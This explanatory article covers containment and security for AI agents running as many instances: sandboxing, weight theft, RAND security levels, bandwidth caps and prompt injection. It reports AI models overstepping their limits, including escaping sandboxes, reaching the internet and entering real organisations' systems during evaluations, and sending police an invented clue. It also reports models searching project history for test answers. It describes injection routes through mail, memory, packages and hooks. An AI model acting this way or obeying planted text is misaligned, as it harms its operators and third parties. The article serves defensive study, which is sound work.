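# Containing and securing autonomous AI agents that run as many separate instances

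## What is an AI agent instance, and what does it mean to contain one?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model works on a task over many steps, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. The tools may include a command line, a web browser or an email account, and the task may take minutes or days. Researchers disagree about what separates agents from simpler software. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of such systems, does not choose among the existing definitions. It uses “autonomy” to mean only automation without a human in the loop, and does not imply that the software has a will of its own.

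An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own task, tools and context (the text it has received and produced so far). Companies run many instances at once. Instances that use the same model usually share its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also run the model.

Containing an instance means setting firm limits on what it can reach, which caps the damage from a mistake, an attack or a bad choice by the model. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* contrasts containment with supervision, in which a person approves or rejects what the agent proposes. Supervision alone worked poorly at Anthropic. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved about 93% of permission requests, and they looked less closely at each one as the number of requests grew.

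### One task, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails its tests. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, combines the developer's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text and sends it to a server that runs the model. The model only produces text, which may include a proposed action such as opening a file or running a command. The harness checks the proposal against any rules the operator has set, carries it out, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model for the next step. The loop ends when the model reports that the work is complete or the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, reports that many deployments run this loop with little or no human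 confirmation of individual actions.

The assets that need protection are kept in different places. The weights normally stay on the model company's servers, and the agent can work without access to the weight files. The code and data being repaired are in a workspace, a folder that the harness's commands can access. A careful operator puts the workspace in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep whatever runs inside it from reaching anything outside. Some sandboxes are containers, which share the host computer's kernel (the core of its operating system). Others are virtual machines, simulated computers with their own kernels and a smaller, stricter interface to the host. Credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that prove a right to use a service, may be stored inside the sandbox, where any command can read them, or outside it. Egress, the data and requests sent to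 an outside network, passes through a filter if the operator has installed one.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs its commands in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The user's credentials stay in the host's password store, and the virtual machine gets a token with narrow rights that lasts for one session. In the first version, the agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine. Anthropic's engineers moved it out because any fault during the virtual machine's startup made the whole product unusable. They judged that the move weakened security only slightly, since the agent's commands still ran inside. A sandbox confines the effects of an agent's tool calls, while the model that generates them usually runs in a data centre elsewhere.

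### What separate instances share

Two instances of this coding agent working for two developers have different tasks and contexts, and each would normally have its own sandbox. But they have much in common underneath.

The weights matter most because every instance shares their weaknesses, so text that tricks one instance will very probably trick another. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work but led the agent to send credentials to an outside address. When the company repeated the prompt 25 times, the theft succeeded 24 times.

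Instances may also share credentials, so a leak from one exposes the services that all of them use. They may download software from the same package store, so a single corrupted package reaches every instance that installs it. They may also read and write the same logs and message boards. When Anthropic's staff discussed the malicious prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat service, somebody pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The staff added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the text. Context can also leak from one session to the next, because agents increasingly keep memory files that the harness reloads.

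Any of these shared items could cause several failures at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Some could also carry messages between instances, as could a covert channel, which passes information through something that nobody intended for communication.

### Two directions of danger

Harm can come from outside or inside the boundary around an agent. Outside attackers may steal a copy of the weights or take over a running instance. They can attack the software around the model by conventional means, sometimes through a zero-day, a flaw unknown to those who could repair it. They can also use prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads, written so that the model takes it as an instruction. The agent itself may also cause harm from inside by acting beyond its task, without any attacker. Anthropic lists misuse by the agent's own user as a further risk.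 That user already has legitimate access, so defenses against outsiders do little.

A sandbox can limit damage whether the model or an attacker causes it. Rashidi argues that even a perfectly aligned model (one that acts as its developers intend) can carry out a dangerous action if the system around it allows the action, and that an attacker who has captured a model gains nothing if the system blocks the action. For example, credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it. The exception is theft of the model's weights, which are stored on servers that the agent's sandbox does not protect.

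An agent can overreach without malice by pursuing a goal past the limits its operators had in mind. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history of changes for the answers to a coding test. In another evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to write and run examples of interaction with web pages. It came across a page about an unsolved murder and used a form to send the police an invented clue. According to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026), the instructions ruled out several sensitive actions but did not mention forms. Anthropic says the message ended up as spam and never reached the investigation.

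Greater ability does not clearly solve this problem. A stronger model misreads situations and makes obvious errors less often than a weak one, but it finds more ways to reach the goal, including some that nobody thought to forbid. The results can also be much worse than a stray form. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests of their hacking skill and entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had begun looking for such incidents after OpenAI reported that its own models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

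Research on access control has been slow to address benign actions that fall outside an agent's task. One paper in Rashidi's survey found such actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting, but none of the survey's papers on access control covers them.

### The agent as an insider

A human-level agent does computer work about as well as a skilled person, but is not beyond human ability in general. Current systems fit this description unevenly. *Our latest work*, a list of publications from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, summarises a November 2026 test in which six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from the institute's own work. None met its standard for an employee. But agents already have as much access as employees. Anthropic's engineers write that a year earlier they would have refused to give Claude enough access to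 take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine.

Security staff have long dealt with insiders, people with legitimate access who could do harm through malice, carelessness or gullibility, and the usual precautions carry over to agents fairly well. Limited rights restrict the damage any one insider can do. Separated duties mean that the person who prepares a payment does not also approve it; the equivalent for a coding agent is a human review before its changes take effect. Audit records let others reconstruct what happened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists similarly familiar measures under blocking interventions, including security for the weights, sandboxing and code review. Agents can also be gullible in the way people are. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor would have followed the same prompt that led an agent to steal credentials in 24 of 25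 runs.

In some ways an agent is easier to guard against than a person. The harness can hold every action until a check has finished, which no employer could do with an employee's every keystroke. Investigators can rerun the same situation many times and count the outcomes. An operator can start each instance with no memory of the previous one.

Other differences favour the agent, most plainly its speed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that present institutions rest on the assumption that oversight at human speed is enough. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, summarises an internal Anthropic study which found that the combined running time of the company's agents first exceeded its employees' working time in March 2026. By August, the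 agents that employees directed interactively ran for six times as long as the employees worked. Running time is a poor measure of useful work, but somebody has to check the output, and in some teams reading all of it could have taken more than half the working week.

A second instance of the same model is also easy to create, but it has the same weights as the first, and so probably many of the same blind spots. A second accountant hired to review a payment has a different education and different blind spots from the first. Separating duties therefore protects less when one instance checks another than when a person does the checking.

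A human insider who considers stealing data risks losing a job and a reputation, and possibly going to prison, but an instance that ends with its task has nothing comparable to lose. This argument is based on the nature of the software, not on an experiment. Training may well make a model less inclined to overstep. But deterrence, which prevents a lot of misconduct in ordinary organisations, has no obvious effect on an agent, so containment depends more on limits that apply before the agent acts.

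### Two sets of older ideas

Many of these precautions go back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial on protecting information in computers from unauthorised use or change. It sets out eight design principles, all of which plainly apply to agents.

| Principle | What it asks for | Example with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | A design simple enough to test and check | A short list of rules in the egress filter |
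| Fail-safe defaults | Refusal unless a rule grants access | No network until the operator allows a destination |
| Complete mediation | A check on every access | The harness checks each tool call, including the thousandth |
| Open design | Security that does not depend on a secret design | Anthropic published the code of Claude Code's sandbox |
| Separation of privilege | Two keys for one lock | An agent writes a change and a person approves it |
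| Least privilege | Only the rights that the job needs | Read-only access for an agent that summarises a database |
| Least common mechanism | As little shared machinery as possible | Separate credentials for separate instances |
| Psychological acceptability | Controls that people can use correctly | Few enough permission requests that users still read them |

*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become standard security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Agents may revive complete mediation, because the harness already handles every tool call. Least common mechanism is harder to follow, because an operator can give each instance its own credentials and logs but cannot give it its own weights without running a different model.

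Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about human users and ordinary programs. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, considered a program that might itself work against its confinement. They started from the theory that an advanced AI with almost any goal would develop subgoals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Pursuit of the assigned task is enough to explain the cases of overreach at Anthropic without this theory. But even if the theory is false, they wrote, it still gives an upper bound on the difficulty of containment.

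They divided containment into seven subproblems:

- Threat modelling: what the system might aim at, and what it is able to do.
- The trade-off between security and usability, since researchers will work around controls that get in their way.
- Concrete mechanisms, such as virtual machines and physical disconnection from networks.
- Sensitive information, which here includes anything that could help the system to understand its confinement or manipulate its keepers.
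- Human factors: staff may release the system under persuasion, by mistake or out of conviction.
- Tripwires, monitors that shut the system down when they detect an anomaly.
- Graceful degradation: several dissimilar layers of defence, so that a flaw in one does not open the rest.

The layers were needed because every major virtualisation and sandboxing product examined had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. Disconnection from the internet was not enough either, because it does not protect the monitoring systems or the integrity of the tests.

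Babcock and his co-authors distinguished three grades of containment based on the trade-off with usability. Light containment uses cheap, convenient tools such as firewalls, virtual machines and software sandboxes. Medium containment adds modest costs, such as live outside supervision or keeping the system from accumulating knowledge of its researchers between runs. Heavy containment would have to hold a superintelligence, and might restrict its output to a few yes-or-no answers. They expected competition to make heavy containment impractical, and so far they seem right, because the products that Anthropic describes use light containment with some live monitoring.

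Parts of the 2017 scheme suit current systems less well. It relied on hiding information from the system, because it assumed that researchers control everything the system learns from. Developers now train models on large amounts of public text, including manuals for common sandboxes, so following the open-design principle of 1975 looks safer. Babcock and colleagues also regarded containment as a tool for testing AI systems until better safety methods arrived, whereas Anthropic uses it as a standing part of commercial products. The 2017 scheme also assumed a single system spread over a cluster of connected machines, and none of its seven subproblems deals with keeping thousands of copies apart.

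### How many instances now run

In August 2026, Anthropic already had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published that September. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. In August it blocked over 21,000 actions, about one in 47,000 of its more than one billion decisions. A separate system reviews activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human.

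These are Anthropic's own figures. Raj's *AI is now building AI* notes that the company plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor such metrics. The count of 30,000 excludes agents on Anthropic's other internal platforms, agents its customers run and those of every other company.

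## How can an agent's weights and code be kept from thieves?

Most of the safeguards around an agent, such as the harness's checks on tool calls, work only while the developer runs it. Someone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without those safeguards. They can also train the model further, so its training to refuse dangerous requests offers little protection. A company can cancel a leaked password in minutes, but nobody can revoke a stolen copy of the weights, which the thief can keep using and copying.

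Stealing a model is also far cheaper than making one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). To run a stolen model, a thief needs only the weights, computing power and the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time: a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

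Weights are easier to guard than most of an AI company's other secrets because the file is huge and few people need to read it directly. An engineer can memorize the model's architecture, for example, and leave with it.

### Attackers and security levels

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or routes by which someone could get closer to the weights. Some are mundane, such as outdated software, guessed passwords, or a forgotten second copy on a less secure server. Others are espionage techniques, such as bribing or extorting an employee, placing a candidate in a job, tampering with equipment before delivery, or reading stray electromagnetic signals from computers. The list also includes an armed break-in. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these routes against real targets. Many of the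 routes are independent of one another, so excellent software security does not make up for an employee who takes bribes.

The experts also estimated the chance that a single operation by each of five classes of attacker would succeed along each route against a target with only basic protection. By these estimates, eight routes are infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for state-level attackers, so a company that plans only for criminals may never have considered them. The estimates are rough averages of opinion. Interviewees mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and about weaker attackers, but much less about break-ins, spies and supply chains. RAND suspects that its figures are, if anything, too low, because many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

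Each security level describes a system that should stop one class of attacker, and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Multifactor login, least privilege, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights on servers only, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
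| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, company insiders | Central weight storage, interfaces that resist copying, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state agencies | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, a ban on unauthorised devices, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, very few trusted suppliers, eight layers |

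RAND defines its highest security level, SL5, more cautiously than the four below it. Systems at the lower levels can "likely" stop their attackers, but for SL5 RAND requires only a plausible claim that the system can.

SL2 does not address insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. This matters more once a company gives thousands of agents the same access as employees. From SL3 upwards, defenders have to assume that the attacker already has some unexpected access or knowledge. At SL4, they rely on hardware instead of software to enforce limits at the critical points.

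### What Security Level 5 would take

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, has since drafted a standard for it. The group works with engineers from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an opponent comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, with years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. Its 43 controls are adapted from a general catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and cover only measures that a company must begin years in advance.

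The company's network for training and internal use is not connected to any outside network. Within it, areas called Weight Enclaves hold the weights and the few systems that need direct access to them. Only tested and cryptographically signed code runs inside an enclave, and nobody may write and try out code there. A research agent's model would therefore run inside the enclave, while the experiments it devises would run outside, in confined environments with limited permissions.

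Buildings take the longest to prepare. The draft borrows from the rules that US intelligence agencies apply to rooms for classified material: unbroken walls, floor and ceiling, no windows unless a safety code requires them, shielding against radio signals, and entrances with two interlocking doors. Chips are slow too, because manufacturers have to design in security features before production begins, so customers must request them before then. The Task Force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to, which would require the buildings and chips to exist already.

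Version 0.1 leaves much undecided, including the bandwidth limits. Enclaves in different buildings are not allowed to connect over a network, and any transfer too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this could make training one model across several sites infeasible, and ask for better ideas.

SL5 is intended mainly for a company whose models are close to automating its own AI research, and an SL5 network has no components the public can reach. A company that sells access to the same model must also run the weights on servers its customers can reach. RAND allowed for this when it called for completely isolated storage "except for production use", and it recommended developing special hardware to narrow that exception. SL5 therefore suits a model that a company keeps for itself much better than one it sells access to.

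### Which level have the leading developers reached?

Outsiders must rely mostly on the companies' own accounts of their security. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 controls that accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They are aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers outside government. Access to the weights requires two people's approval, and staff computers run only approved programs. Anthropic called its bandwidth limits preliminary and said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. Judging by the attackers it names, the company was aiming near SL3, but SL3 requires protection against insiders that Anthropic did not claim to have finished. A list of controls also doesn't show how well they would work against a competent thief.

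Rivals had promised less. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, first author on RAND's 2024 report, points out that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help somebody cause mass casualties. OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo was reading the 2025 editions of the companies' safety frameworks, and later editions may differ. Either company may also do more than it has publicly committed to.

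There is less doubt about SL5. The SL5 Task Force, in its undated project page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, puts current best practice below SL5 and expects it to stay there until after AI research is automated, unless something changes. The Task Force has an interest in making its project seem urgent. But the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic both contributed to the draft standard, so some of the people writing the requirements know how far their companies have to go. The best reading of this evidence is that at least one leading developer was operating at around SL3 in 2025. None has been shown to have reached SL4.

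### Fewer copies and fewer people

A company cannot guard copies of the weights that it does not know about. RAND says many other protections depend on keeping all the weights on a small number of controlled, monitored systems, and it calls for companies to track copies from SL2 onwards. At SL3, authorised staff can reach the weights only through a narrow software interface that makes copying difficult. This is less inconvenient than one might expect, since people who test a model usually need its answers rather than the weights file.

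The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number is cut drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, unjustified or infeasible. Better interfaces make this disagreement less important, because they let hundreds of people work with a model while only a few can access its weights directly.

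Two-person rules guard against the people who still have access. Thiergart and colleagues require two approvals, one of them from a specially vetted custodian, for operations on the weights and on the keys that protect them. Two vetted people must also be present whenever anyone is in the rooms that house the system. A corrupt, coerced or careless employee then cannot take the weights alone. The rule fails if both people collude, or if the second approves out of habit, as users of Claude Code did with the great majority of its permission requests. Habitual approval should be less of a problem for weights, because requests to copy them ought to be rare enough for somebody to read.

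Screening is meant to make collusion less likely. The draft standard sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels. Candidates fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and at the two highest levels the company also interviews them and their references. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at the middle level must report foreign contacts, and staff above that level must also give notice of travel. Custodians of the weights accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

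When vetting staff, a private employer can search only the sources the law allows. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against a state that may spend years placing or recruiting an insider, and suggest that companies may need government help. They leave open how to screen staff abroad and how much monitoring is feasible under California and Illinois privacy laws.

### Encryption while the model runs

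Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, because a thief without the key cannot read them. But a chip cannot normally compute with encrypted weights, so they must be decrypted whenever the model runs, which is all the time for a model that serves thousands of agents.

Confidential computing narrows this gap by decrypting the weights only in a protected part of the processor that even the host computer's administrator cannot read. The chip carries a secret identity key from the factory and starts only with firmware that the manufacturer has signed. It then produces a signed record of its identity and configuration, which is called attestation. The owner of the weights checks this record before sending them. The chip closes its memory to the host, decrypts the weights, does the calculation and encrypts the result before opening any memory again. An intruder who controls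 the host computer sees only encrypted data going in and out.

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly on two points, one of which was confidential computing, although in 2024 they did not think it was ready for production use. Gaps remained in 2026. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on a protected area of the host's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, and that commercial designs are not intended to withstand physical attack. Current products also do not stop someone from combining individually permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, might address this by having the chip's firmware check the order of tasks, and it also removes the need to trust the host processor. A company could also restrict the chip to bundles of operations that the company has verified in advance, which avoids waiting for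 a vendor but may be more complicated to set up.

Someone who alters a chip's design or interferes in the factory could install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. The draft standard has companies test a sample of AI chips before accepting delivery, inspect critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests, and pass their security requirements down to subcontractors. For traffic between buildings, it calls for two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Using different manufacturers is harder for the AI chips themselves, so the draft asks for several suppliers only where the market allows, and for other precautions where it does not.

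### Limits on outbound bandwidth

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a cap on how fast data can leave the computers that hold them delays a theft far more than it delays ordinary messages. Anthropic introduced such caps in 2025, together with systems that look for unusual outbound traffic and can block it. It expects eventually to set the caps so low that even an intruder who controlled much of its network would find it very hard to steal the weights before somebody noticed. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if every other defence fails and nobody detects the attack.

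A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. If the whole cluster of computers is limited to sending out 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who uses the entire allowance needs about 100 days to copy out the model.

Suppose the operator instead limits each instance to 10 megabytes a day, which looks a thousand times stricter. A cluster of 30,000 instances, about the number that Anthropic had at work on its busiest internal platform in August 2026, could then send out 300 gigabytes a day, enough to send out the whole model in a little over three days. The limit must therefore apply to the cluster's total outbound traffic, at a boundary that all of it has to cross.

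Sharing 10 gigabytes a day among 30,000 instances gives each about 333 kilobytes, or perhaps 55,000 words of plain English. That is plenty for an agent that reports its findings in prose, but far too little for one that delivers images or large data sets. The trade-off gets worse as the fleet grows, because legitimate output increases with the number of instances while the weights stay the same size. With 90,000 instances, the operator would have to cut each allowance to a third or accept that thieves could copy the weights in 33 days.

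Thiergart and colleagues admit that their cap assumes the model is much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. They suggest moving systems that use a lot of data inside and sending out only summaries, or removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its replies. These measures may be enough for internal research, but even with them a popular public service could need to send out far more than 10 gigabytes a day.

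The cap also only delays a theft. A thief who first stores each parameter in half a byte, which makes the model somewhat worse, needs 50 days instead of 100. The delay helps only if someone discovers the theft while it is under way, or if the model loses most of its value before the copy is complete. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits in general. Some considered them incredibly useful and nearly painless, while others considered them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. Judging by the arithmetic, both camps could be right about different systems, depending on how much data each system needs to send.

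### Know-how and imitation

A bandwidth cap can't protect a secret short enough to state in one sentence. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's method to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. A rival that steals the techniques could skip years of work and train its own models.

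Such knowledge is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen. The study identifies 44 attack vectors. Its participants rated those involving people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs, because employees unintentionally reveal information at conferences and parties.

The five insight security levels correspond to the five classes of attacker and supplement suitable protection for the weights. The main principle is compartmentalisation, which limits how many people know the whole of a technique and how many machines hold it. The two lowest levels consist largely of good practice that most leading developers may already follow. The third adds formal classification of information, network segmentation and a programme against insider threats. The two highest would require isolated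 facilities, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these restrictions on know-how to hurt productivity more than those on weights, because they affect everyday work. A company may reasonably choose a high security level for its weights and a low one for its know-how.

Agents make compartmentalisation harder. An agent that improves research code has to read it, so each instance with broad access is another place from which the techniques could leak. But limiting access by task is easier with agents than with human researchers, who would be irritated at not knowing what their colleagues are doing.

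A rival can also imitate a model without stealing its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The new model will probably be weaker, but it can gain much of the original's ability without its safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges in total.

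RAND's SL3 measures include limiting the number of queries from the same credentials. By Anthropic's figures, the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy customer could easily exceed. As with bandwidth, a limit on each account does little against someone who can use many accounts, so the defender has to recognise which accounts belong together. Monitoring for malicious queries, another SL3 measure, may help with that. RAND's experts thought the effectiveness of most such AI-specific defences very uncertain, and a company that sells access to a model can hardly avoid providing some answers to people who want to imitate it.

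### Is protection against states worth attempting?

There are serious arguments that keeping an agent's weights and code from the most capable states may be impossible. The director of the FBI has implied that China employs more than 175,000 hackers, and the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. Some of RAND's experts claimed that no system could ever be a significant obstacle to a top-priority operation by the most capable states. If they are right, a company that isolates its network and searches its staff slows its own work without significantly hindering such an operation, while a less careful competitor moves ahead.

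Other experts held almost the opposite view, that SL3 would be enough against everybody. This disagreement is a reason not to treat the pessimistic answer as settled. Even if the pessimists are right, their answer applies only to a handful of top-priority operations. SL4 is aimed at standard operations, and leading agencies can carry out more than 100 of those a year. A state that must use one of its few top-priority operations to steal a single model may prefer another target. Criminals and disgruntled employees are far more numerous than elite spies, and the measures against them work whether or not SL5 is attainable.

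To answer the objection about cost, Nevo proposes that governments and companies develop the chips, vetting and buildings for SL5 now, but deploy them only if a model becomes important enough. Nevo also proposes small government pilot facilities that would run models but not train them. In an emergency, these could also house a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. Full-scale secure data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Companies would not pay for this by themselves, because the public bears most of the damage from a theft and a firm that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't.

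This is a good argument for starting on the slow items, since a building started in an emergency will be finished too late. It is a weaker argument about when to activate SL5. The theft of a copy can't be undone, so the company has to activate SL5 before the model is worth a top-priority operation to steal. But developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and six months is a long wait if models are improving quickly. A company that takes the plan seriously would therefore have to train some models under SL5 that turn out not to need it, and would face the competitive disadvantage sooner than Nevo hoped.

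### What the law requires

European and Californian law both address weight security, though neither prescribes one of RAND's levels. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text from July 2025, to show compliance. Signatories name the attackers they intend to withstand, who must include insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. These are roughly the attackers SL3 protects against. The suggested measures include encryption, background checks and a register of every place the weights are held. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

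California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders. Developers choose the level of protection themselves, but face civil penalties if they do not follow their published framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury.

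## How do outsiders take over a running agent, and what stops them?

An attacker who cannot copy a model's weights may still be able to use the model by taking over an agent that someone else is running. That agent is already logged in to its owner's accounts and has permission to act in them. Prompt injection is the easiest way to do this, because the attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it.

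### Why planted text works

Suppose an assistant can read and send its owner's mail. The owner asks for a summary of the morning's messages, which include a garden centre newsletter. The newsletter's small print contains an instruction for any AI assistant to reply with the word "tulip". The harness adds the messages to the text containing the owner's request, and the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. The model may output only the summary, or it may also write a reply to the garden centre, which the harness sends because the assistant is allowed to send mail.

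A line asking for the owner's password-reset messages could reach the agent by the same route as the harmless "tulip". *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) attributes the problem to models following instructions in whatever they read, without being able to tell reliably whose instructions they are. Willison, a programmer, named the attack "prompt injection" after SQL injection, in which a visitor to a website types a database command into a form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. A language model receives instructions and outside text in a single sequence. Developers can mark where outside text begins and train the model to give that text less authority, but the marks are part of the same sequence, and the training reduces the chance that the model will obey outside text without eliminating it.

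The assistant also can't ignore every instruction in a message. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes replying with the information a sender wants among a mail assistant's ordinary jobs, and this requires the assistant to act on what a stranger wrote. Whether it should do so depends on what the owner meant, which no mark in the text can settle.

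These attacks work on commercial products. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let attackers steal data without the owner clicking on anything (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). By June 2025 Willison had listed more than a dozen affected products, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left, but the models could still follow instructions planted in the text.

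### Memory, packages, tools and settings

Long-term memory can make a single injection permanent. If the garden centre's newsletter gets the assistant to save a note about always answering "tulip", the harness will load that note into later sessions, even after the owner deletes the newsletter. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents keep more memory.

The main protection is to store trusted and untrusted text separately. The harness saves the owner's instructions in the trusted store and anything derived from outside text in the untrusted store, and treats only the contents of the trusted store as instructions. The harness has to do the sorting because a model compromised by an injection may save the attacker's note as the owner's. This separation makes memory less useful, because even a helpful note belongs in the untrusted store if the agent wrote it after reading both the owner's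 request and a stranger's message. Anthropic also expects operators to need classifiers that check what an agent loads at the start of a session.

Software packages are a more conventional way in. A compromised package can run its own code in the agent's workspace without having to fool the model at all. Three protections come from ordinary software security:

- Pinning a version means installing exactly the release that somebody has checked, so that a malicious update does not arrive unnoticed.
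- A digital signature shows who published the package and that nobody has altered it since.
- A provenance record states which source code and which build process produced the package, which helps to expose tampering between the two.

None of these defenses helps if the publisher is dishonest or the pinned version was already bad. They also protect only against harmful code. Anthropic points out that a connector to a code-sharing site can pass every malware check and still load an introductory file containing malicious instructions into the model's context. A signature on that file would prove who wrote it but wouldn't show that it is safe for a model to read.

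Plug-ins and tool servers give an agent extra abilities, often through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The operator can read the code of a locally installed tool and pin its version, but whoever runs a remote tool can change it after the operator has approved it. Anthropic therefore advises treating remote tools from outside its reviewed directory as untrusted and trying them on fake data first. Anthropic also inspects what tools return before the model reads it, even though this adds delay. If a poisoned result leads an agent to send data out, the log won't reveal the attack afterwards because it shows only a successful, authorised request.

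Some configuration files are dangerous because they start programs. A "hook", for example, is a command that a coding tool runs automatically when a certain event happens. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that a poisoned hook in a shared project can affect everyone who copies the project, and that hooks often run outside the sandbox. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three similar flaws in Claude Code, in which the program acted on material in a project folder before asking the user whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed them by making the program wait for the user's answer.

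NVIDIA recommends never letting agents change their own configuration files, even with the user's approval, so that a person has to edit them by hand. This stops a hijacked agent from loosening its own restrictions. It doesn't protect against a malicious settings file that arrives with someone else's project, so NVIDIA also recommends running hooks and tool start-up scripts inside the sandbox.

### Training and filters

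Developers train models to resist planted instructions, much as they train them to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI uses an attacking model called GPT-Red for this. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red and the defending models learn at the same time. GPT-Red earns a reward when it makes a defender fail. A defender earns one when it resists the attack and still finishes its original task, so it can't earn the reward just by refusing to work.

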